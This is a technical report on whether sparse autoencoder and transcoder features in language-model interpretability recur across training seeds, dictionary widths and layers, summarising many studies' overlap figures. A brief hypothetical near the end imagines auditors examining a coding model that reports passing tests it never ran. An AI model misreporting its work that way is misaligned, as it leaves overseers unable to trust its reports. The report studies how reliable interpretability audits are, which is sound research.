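# What it costs to check interpretability results by retraining the tools that produced them

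## What is being replicated, and why might one run not be enough?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. For large language models, much of this work relies on decomposition tools, which are smaller neural networks that split the studied model's internal activity into many simpler parts that a researcher can inspect one at a time. Researchers train these tools from random starting values, and two runs on the same data produce different sets of parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their parts. A finding from a single run may therefore be partly due to chance. One way to check is to retrain the tool and see whether the finding recurs. Whether that is worth doing depends on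 how often it changes a conclusion and how much computing it takes.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and writes to it and it does no processing of its own. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have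 tens of thousands in large ones.

Reading these numbers one at a time explains little. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single number in it has to stand for anything. Neurons inside the MLP are not much easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked at one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts are present at any one time.

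### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and the task is to recover the set. The most common decomposition tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation *h*, turns it into a list *z* of feature strengths that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(E h + b)

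ĥ = D z + c

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature and measures how strongly each feature seems to be present. The sparsity rule σ sets most of those measurements to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction, and b and c are constant offsets. The features that one SAE has learned make up its dictionary, and the number of them is its width. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a single layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. "Feature" here means a unit of the SAE, which the studied model may or may not use. Bricken and colleagues were explicitly agnostic about whether it does.

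To get training data, researchers run the studied model over a large body of text and save its activations, a step known as activation harvesting. Training then adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second term penalises using too many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

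Three sparsity rules are in wide use. ReLU sets negative measurements to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs a penalty, usually the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty). TopK keeps the *k* largest measurements and drops the others, so it needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs. This rule gives each feature a learned threshold, sets measurements below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

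A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no offsets, it measures 3, 4 and 5. TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 8), a squared error of 25. Lowering every measurement by 4 before applying ReLU removes the first two features but also cuts the third from 5 to 1, so the output is (0.6, 0.8) and the squared error is still 16. JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5 removes the first two features and keeps the full 5. Training would adjust a real ReLU encoder further than this, but some shrinkage would remain because the L1 penalty pulls every strength towards zero.

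Transcoders have nearly the same design as SAEs but a different target. An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features describe a step of computation rather than a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers at once. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the features of layers 1 to ℓ, and training minimises the error summed over all layers. Replacing the MLPs with a CLT gives a "replacement model". The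 largest one for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.

### Why the seed can decide the answer

The loss may not have a single best solution, and the toy dictionary shows one reason. With two features allowed, (3, 4) can be written exactly as 5 times the third feature, or as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. An L1 penalty would favour the first version (5 against 7), but a plain TopK loss is zero for both. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders reach the same accuracy but activate different features on a non-negligible share of inputs.

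There is also more than one possible dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats SAEs and transcoders in one framework and shows that, when the tool has more features than the data has true ones, many solutions give zero loss, and some of them recover none of the true features. The analysis uses a simplified loss that holds when true features rarely occur together.

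The ambiguity gets worse if a concept does not lie along a single line. Days of the week, for example, sit on a circle in some models' activations. Suppose such a concept fills a plane, and one run learns three directions in it at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, using at most two features. Yet each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual standard the two runs share no features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that much of the reported instability may be of this kind, with runs describing the same curved shape in different but equally valid ways. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that a standard SAE does better on its own objective by placing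 extra directions in such a plane than by using only the two needed to span it, which leaves more room for runs to differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested the idea on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one shared plane, and trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on where the plane was. This shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable features but not, as the researchers say, that it produces every unstable feature in a real model.

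Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Tang and colleagues give a very small example, with two true features and an SAE of width two. One SAE feature responds to both true features and the other never activates. The loss is 1 when it could be 0, but as long as the same inputs activate the same features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower it. Without measures to prevent it, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of SAE features stop activating. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to this kind of loss landscape, which has many local optima, though they had expected the optima to overlap more than they did.

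A run's result therefore depends on its random starting weights, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed the starting weights but kept the data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also selects the text samples, so changing it changes more than the starting weights. Overlooking a shared seed can also make agreement between SAEs look better than it is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in aligning features between neighbouring Gemma layers probably depended on that.

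### Three checks that are easy to confuse

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes feature 556 in its dictionary, which activates mostly on apostrophes and helps the model predict the "s" that often follows. Someone who doubts this could check it in several ways, all of which might be called replication.

Researchers could rerun the analysis by feeding fresh text to the same SAE and checking whether feature 556 still activates on apostrophes. This takes little compute and catches coding mistakes, samples that were too small, and labels based on wishful thinking. But because the SAE hasn't been retrained, any accidents of its training remain.

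They could retrain the tool, with a new seed and perhaps another width or a neighbouring layer, and look for an apostrophe feature in the new dictionary. The number 556 won't help them find it there, so they need a rule for recognising the feature if it reappears.

Researchers could also intervene on the studied model. Cunningham and colleagues subtracted the feature from the residual stream, and the prediction that fell most was "s", as expected. Ameisen and colleagues depend on such tests because their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, they suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. Across prompts, they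 found the interventions generally consistent with their account, with some deviations.

A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another. Intervening on a direction may strongly change the model's output even though other directions could describe the same plane, and the next training run then lacks that feature. A feature can also appear in every run yet have little effect on what the model does. This report is about retraining, and the other two checks matter here mainly because retraining cannot replace them, or because they might sometimes replace it.

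### What retraining can and cannot show

Recurrence in independent runs shows only that a result doesn't depend on one draw of starting weights, which other common evidence doesn't establish. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic scoring method, which has a language model describe each feature and then tests the description, could still score these features highly. Reappearance across seeds distinguished the random model from a trained one much better, because most of the stable features vanished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that seed dependence limits how much we can trust claims about individual SAE features.

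However, runs can agree and all be wrong. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a prerequisite, because runs that find different features can't all have found the true ones. Runs share an architecture, a loss and usually a dataset, so they also share any errors those cause. For example, the L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths under every seed, so a hundred runs would all reproduce the shrinkage. If a feature doesn't reappear, it may have been an accident, or the second run may have represented the same region of activation space with other directions.

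### When two features count as the same

Shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what the SAE does, so comparing two dictionaries requires first deciding which features correspond. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two features' directions after scaling each to length one. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two features match if their similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

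In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so features don't reach the 0.7 threshold by luck. But a cosine of 0.7 still corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, with about half of one feature's squared length outside the other's direction, so matched features are similar but not necessarily nearly identical. Raising the threshold lowers the share of stable features for every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, but it does not change how the types rank.

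Paulo and Belrose match features one-to-one, using the Hungarian algorithm to give each feature a different partner so that average similarity is as high as possible. They run it separately on encoder and decoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues match many-to-one, pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary by decoder direction, even if another feature has the same neighbour. If one dictionary holds two near-copies of a feature and the other holds one, many-to-one matching counts both copies as found, while one-to-one matching leaves one without its proper partner. The choice of rule seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%; Paulo and Belrose also found only a small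 difference.

Many-to-one matching takes much less computation than one-to-one pairing, and it assesses each feature separately. The share of other runs in which a feature has a match estimates the probability that it will reappear. Many-to-one matching also works better for dictionaries of different widths, where a full one-to-one pairing is impossible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore pairs features one-to-one between seeds of equal width and matches them independently across widths. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prefer a single score for the whole dictionary, the mean correlation between paired features. This avoids a threshold but doesn't show whether the feature behind a particular claim reappeared.

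All these rules compare directions, but an SAE also assigns each feature a strength on each input. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still differ in which features are active in a given sentence, so Nelson and colleagues also compare the feature strengths that two runs assign to the same input.

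## How much do the features change with seed, size and layer?

Paulo and Belrose found the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, using SAEs with 131,072 features on one of its MLPs. Most of their experiments used Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of its sixth MLP, using the same 8 billion tokens for each, and two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where both work, gives 53% for what looks like the same set-up, so both figures are best treated as approximate.

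Pairs of features fell into two fairly distinct groups. In one, the two features had high cosine similarity and tended to respond to the same kind of text, while in the other they were close to unrelated. The 0.7 threshold therefore mostly separates groups that were already far apart.

Training more SAEs finds matches for some of the unmatched features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight, down from 58% when it was compared with only one other. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, the share still unmatched after eight comparisons would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%, so features must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The curve that best fits the decline levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would have no counterpart however many SAEs one trained.

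Some of these one-off features look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy which passages would activate the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something else. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have known this feature existed.

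### How often a given feature reappears

Comparing two runs gives one number for a whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each feature, so they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, kept the 64 largest measurements per token, and saw a billion tokens. They took one SAE as the reference and estimated each of its features' reappearance probability:

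p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

N is the number of other runs, here 95. Xᵢ is the number of those runs in which feature *i* has a match. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 runs has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.8.

The mean probability over all features was about 0.75, but few features were close to the mean. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95, which here means a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. By these definitions, 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. More than a thousand of those in between were just below the 0.95 cut-off.

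Unstable features often respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or containing "wr", while typical stable ones respond to the phrase "so as to", to reflexive pronouns, or to words about peace and calm. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified new features as stable or unstable 88% of the time from their descriptions alone. Unstable features also activate less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them has little effect on the model's predictions.

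Rarity only partly explains why some features have no counterpart in other runs. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that the features that activated least often tended to be unmatched, but many unmatched features activated more often than those that appeared in every run.

The type of SAE makes a large difference. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 layer 7, all from SAEs with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

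| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
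| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a batch of tokens instead of to each token, which makes almost no difference. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of *k*, which makes it more stable but somewhat less accurate. ReLU SAEs have hardly any unstable features, but with about 62 active features they leave 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK with 64. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK on GPT-2.

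JumpReLU may be the better compromise. At an explained variance of 0.902, it has about a third as many unstable features as TopK, though it uses 93 active features to TopK's 80. This is evidence against the guess in EleutherAI's post that JumpReLU would behave much like TopK.

In TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable. For *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs at each of three values of *k* on Pythia 70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. About 64% of features had a match in both other runs at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and only 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, almost four-fifths of the features activated too rarely to analyse, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. An SAE that can use 256 directions to describe a 512-dimensional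 activation is hardly sparse, so little constrains it to one set of directions.

Lim and colleagues also checked whether features that match in direction behave alike. At *k* = 64 and *k* = 128, the activations of a stable feature and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. This supports the 0.7 threshold, at least for features that every run finds.

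### Why 30% and 0.75 can both be right

The average reappearance probability over all features is the share of features that have a match in a typical other run. The 0.75 from GPT-2 is therefore a 75% overlap, which is the figure to compare with 30% on Llama. The 52% of stable features is a stricter count because it includes only features that appear in nearly every run.

The two numbers come from very different SAEs. Llama 3 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model, and its SAE had eight times as many features. The gap is smaller on Pythia 160M, which both teams studied with 32,768 features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features at layer 7 were stable, each reappearing in at least 95% of runs. The average overlap was therefore at least 54% (0.57 × 0.95), compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

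The matching rule probably accounts for part of what remains. Both teams use a threshold of 0.7, but only Paulo and Belrose apply it to the encoder as well as the decoder. If a feature writes in the same direction in two runs but the encoders detect it differently, it counts as a match in the other study but not in theirs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting two counts, a loose one based on the best decoder match and the strict one from Paulo and Belrose. The Pythia experiments also differ in other ways, including the training text and the place in the model (an MLP's output in one, the residual stream in the other), and the published results aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

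*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the rule of thumb that fewer than half of features often survive a change of seed. This fits the strict counts for TopK SAEs but is too pessimistic for ReLU SAEs and for counts that use only the decoder. Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations when the design is well chosen, but their score is an average similarity, so it can't be compared with either 30% or 75%.

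Agreement between runs also depends on what the runs have in common. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports retraining SAEs for PaliGemma 2, an image-and-text model, with a different seed and data order. Between the two runs, 84% of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, far above any other figure here for so strict a threshold. But the comparison paired features by their position in the dictionary, and over 99.5% of features had their best match at the same position. Independent random initializations would put matching features at different positions, so the two runs almost certainly started from the same weights. The result therefore shows that the features survive a change in data order, but it is little evidence of how they would fare with a new initialization.

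Changing the training text is a harsher test. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs with 16,384 features trained on separate collections of text, such as Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia datasets. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in the other SAE. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%. So a fair number of SAE features don't depend on the particular text, but a researcher who changes the seed and the text together won't know which change made a feature disappear.

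### The region that unstable features share

Even when a feature has no match in another run, that run may still have captured some of the same information. In Gerasimov and colleagues' test on artificial data, the true features that lay in one plane seldom reappeared individually across runs, but the runs agreed much better on the plane itself.

The researchers could recover some of the hidden features. They took the examples in which exactly one unstable feature was active and subtracted everything the SAE attributed to its other features. Each remainder should be close to one of the true features in the plane. They grouped these remainders into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a new direction, which brought the dictionary noticeably closer to the true features. The method isn't practical for a language model, because it requires knowing how many true features there are.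 Even on the artificial data, retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve the reconstruction.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 in three ways. First, they measured the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions its directions use. In equal-sized groups, it was about 500 of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones. Second, they found that the main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted for the unstable features in other runs nearly as well as for those in the first. Third, they trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on a run it had not been trained on.

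The evidence for a shared region is good, but the region is large. A random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of the squared length of any direction in a 768-dimensional space (500 / 768), so runs would agree somewhat by chance. The classifier is more convincing here because it has to distinguish unstable features from all the others.

When the same region recurs across training runs but the individual features don't, the recurrence supports only some findings. Two runs with no matching features could still support the claim that a layer represents days of the week in a certain plane. But the recurrence of a 500-dimensional region containing a particular feature is little evidence that the feature detects words starting with "Tor".

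### Wider and narrower dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds falls as the dictionary gets wider. The clearest figures come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which compared TopK transcoders of five widths on layer 22 of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 (30%) had a strong match in another seed, compared with 22,000 (2%) with a million features. Making the transcoder 32 times as wide roughly doubled the number of reproducible features, and nearly all of the added capacity went to features without a strong match in the other seed.

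In the narrowest transcoder, 78% of the features shared between seeds were what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, meaning that both the encoder and the decoder closely match a single neuron of the MLP. It makes sense that these features recur, since the neurons are the same whichever seed the transcoder starts from. But at a million features, just over half of the shared features were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts don't fully support their claim that only neuron features recur across seeds.

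*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives similar results for SAEs on gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a piece of text into a single vector. SAEs trained with two different seeds matched on 92% of features at a width of 512, on 87% at 4,096 and on 55% at 32,768. In the main experiments, the number of active features also rose from 32 to 64 between the last two widths, which may explain part of the drop.

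Gerasimov and colleagues found a less clear pattern. They tried three widths on three layers of three models, and the table shows results for the narrowest and the widest.

| Model and layer | Unstable (16,384 features) | Stable (16,384) | Unstable (65,536 features) | Stable (65,536) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
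| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

The stable share fell with width at every layer in Gemma, but it rose at layer 4 in both smaller models. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. These widths span only a factor of four, so they are a weaker test than the transcoders, but they show that width isn't the only influence. Training length could also matter, because overlap grows as training continues and a wide dictionary probably needs more training than a narrow one to reach the same point.

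The row for GPT-2 layer 7 also shows how much these shares depend on the method of counting. At 16,384 features it gives 45% stable and 8% unstable, whereas the earlier comparison of SAE types gave 52% and 10% for what seems to be the same set-up. One possible reason is that the figures in this row come from fewer runs. With fewer than 20 comparisons, a single miss puts a feature below the 95% cut-off for stable features and a single match puts it above the 5% cut-off for unstable ones, so both groups shrink.

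All of this concerns two dictionaries of the same width. When the widths differ, a broad feature in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. A researcher who retrained at the larger width and looked for the original feature might conclude that it had failed to replicate, even though the new SAE covered the same material in more detail.

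Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to distinguish feature splitting from the discovery of something new. They trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They then added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicates it. They call this a reconstruction feature, and it can be added only if the corresponding features of the smaller SAE are removed.

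Testing every combination of features would take far too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to lower the smaller SAE's error if the feature's cosine with every feature already there was below 0.7, and tended to raise it otherwise. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine of about 0.3. On text where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger SAE. Adding all the new features together cut the smaller SAE's error by nearly 10%.

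By comparison, when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of features had a match. This high figure agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found for ReLU SAEs, the type used here. It also means that the novel features come mostly from the change in width, not from chance differences between runs.

On Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line between redundant and missing features fell at a cosine of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.7. A feature whose best match in the smaller SAE has a cosine of 0.5 would be redundant by the 0.4 threshold but count as missing by the 0.7 one. A threshold of 0.7 may therefore be too strict for some models, at least when comparing SAEs of different widths.

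Stitching also revealed features in the larger SAE that each resembled several features of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with room for nine can learn one feature for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. A penalty on active features favours the larger SAE, even though it contains no new information and no longer has a feature for blue.

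To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, treating each of the 49,152 directions as a data point. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and space, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given the descriptions of the pieces, it picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The pieces also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the pieces leave out a good deal of the original features.

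Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives the one correct dictionary and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes, more optimistically, that models build their representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, many features of a small SAE should also appear in every larger one. For two embedding models, about 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 features.

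The theory also predicts that splitting should be temporary, and in some cases it was. In the SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to words starting with "a" and caught 96% of those starting with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent caught only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature responded to them instead. In the largest SAEs, a general "a" feature returned alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the small SAEs as many active features per input as the largest had, so too tight a limit on active features may cause much of the splitting.

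The two studies used different SAE types on different kinds of model, and their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that larger dictionaries keep much of what smaller ones contain and add a lot that is new. A feature's absence from a smaller dictionary is therefore weak evidence against it, since the dictionary may have had no room for it. Absence from a larger dictionary is stronger evidence, but only if a search finds no set of more specific features that together cover the same inputs.

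### Layers

GPT-2 shows the clearest trend with depth. At 16,384 features, its unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10, while its stable share rose. Gemma's unstable share fell too, from 4% to 0.5%, but its stable share dipped in the middle layer. With 65,536 features, Gemma's unstable share was about 2% at all three layers. Pythia shows no simple pattern with depth at either width.

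By contrast, Paulo and Belrose, who worked mostly with MLP outputs, found that overlap in Pythia was nearly constant through the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more than those on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in transcoders for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activations in early layers and more than half from about the middle of the model onwards. If neuron features are the most likely to recur, transcoders trained with different seeds should agree more in later layers, but the counts by seed cover only layer 22.

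*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature and removing its match from another seed have similar effects on the output of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The share of matched pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. This could happen even if the directions matched equally well at every layer, because an early edit passes through more layers, which gives small differences between two directions more chances to grow.

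Retraining on another layer is a different kind of replication from retraining with another seed, because the new SAE describes different activations. A feature can be missing because the model hasn't computed it yet or no longer uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features in GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. A match in a neighbouring layer is therefore some support for a feature, but the lack of one doesn't count against it the way it would in the same layer.

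### Which models researchers have tested

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The most thorough study, with 96 runs, used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M account for much of the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues went up to Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared seeds on Gemma 3 4B, and Paulo and Belrose did so on Llama 3 8B. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) included Qwen3-8B in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, but they compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. On Gemma 2 2B, they found that strict matches with a fully trained SAE rose from 2% to 29% as the data increased tenfold.

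No one appears to have published a comparison of seeds on a frontier language model. The closest work is on gemini-embedding-2, a large commercial model that doesn't write text. The SAEs in that work decompose the model's final output vector, not its internal activations, so the results don't show how features vary by layer.

Results from small models also don't show clearly whether features become less stable as models grow. Paulo and Belrose report less overlap in larger models, but their larger models also had wider SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues held the width fixed, Gemma 2 2B's features were more stable than GPT-2's in almost every comparison, so greater model size may not in itself make features less stable. But 16,384 features is a small dictionary for Gemma, whose residual stream is three times as wide as GPT-2's, and laboratories use far wider dictionaries on their largest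 models. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features, about 16 times as many as the transcoder in which only 2% of features recurred.

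## Do the conclusions change, or only the features?

A dictionary can change a lot between runs without changing what a researcher concludes from it. Measuring the effect on conclusions directly would require retraining the tools behind a set of published findings with new seeds and counting how many findings still hold. No one appears to have done this, but there is evidence on parts of the question. Which part matters depends on what the researcher is claiming.

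Suppose auditors are studying a coding model that sometimes reports passing tests it never ran. In one SAE they find a feature that activates when this happens. They might make any of these claims:

- There is a feature for false test reports.
- The model represents the fact that its report is false.
- A circuit running through this feature produces the false reports.
- The feature can detect false reports, or steer the model away from making them.
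- Neither this feature nor any other worrying one was active in a sample of the model's everyday work, so nothing worrying was going on there.

The claim that the feature exists is literally true, because anyone can load the same SAE and find it. Retraining with a new seed tests the stronger claim that the feature is more than an accident of one training run. Based on the overlaps already given, an average feature would fail that test in about a quarter of new runs on GPT-2 and in 70% on Llama 3 8B.

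High interpretability scores and low reconstruction error, the evidence researchers usually offer for a feature, don't establish that it would reappear after retraining. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers froze parts of their SAEs at random values and trained only the rest. Automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those of fully trained SAEs. A perfect score is still some evidence of stability, since Gerasimov and colleagues found perfect scores about 4.5 times as often among stable features as among unstable ones. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, when compute is limited, reconstruction error can seem to have levelled off while the directions learned under different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

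### Do the features that change matter to the model?

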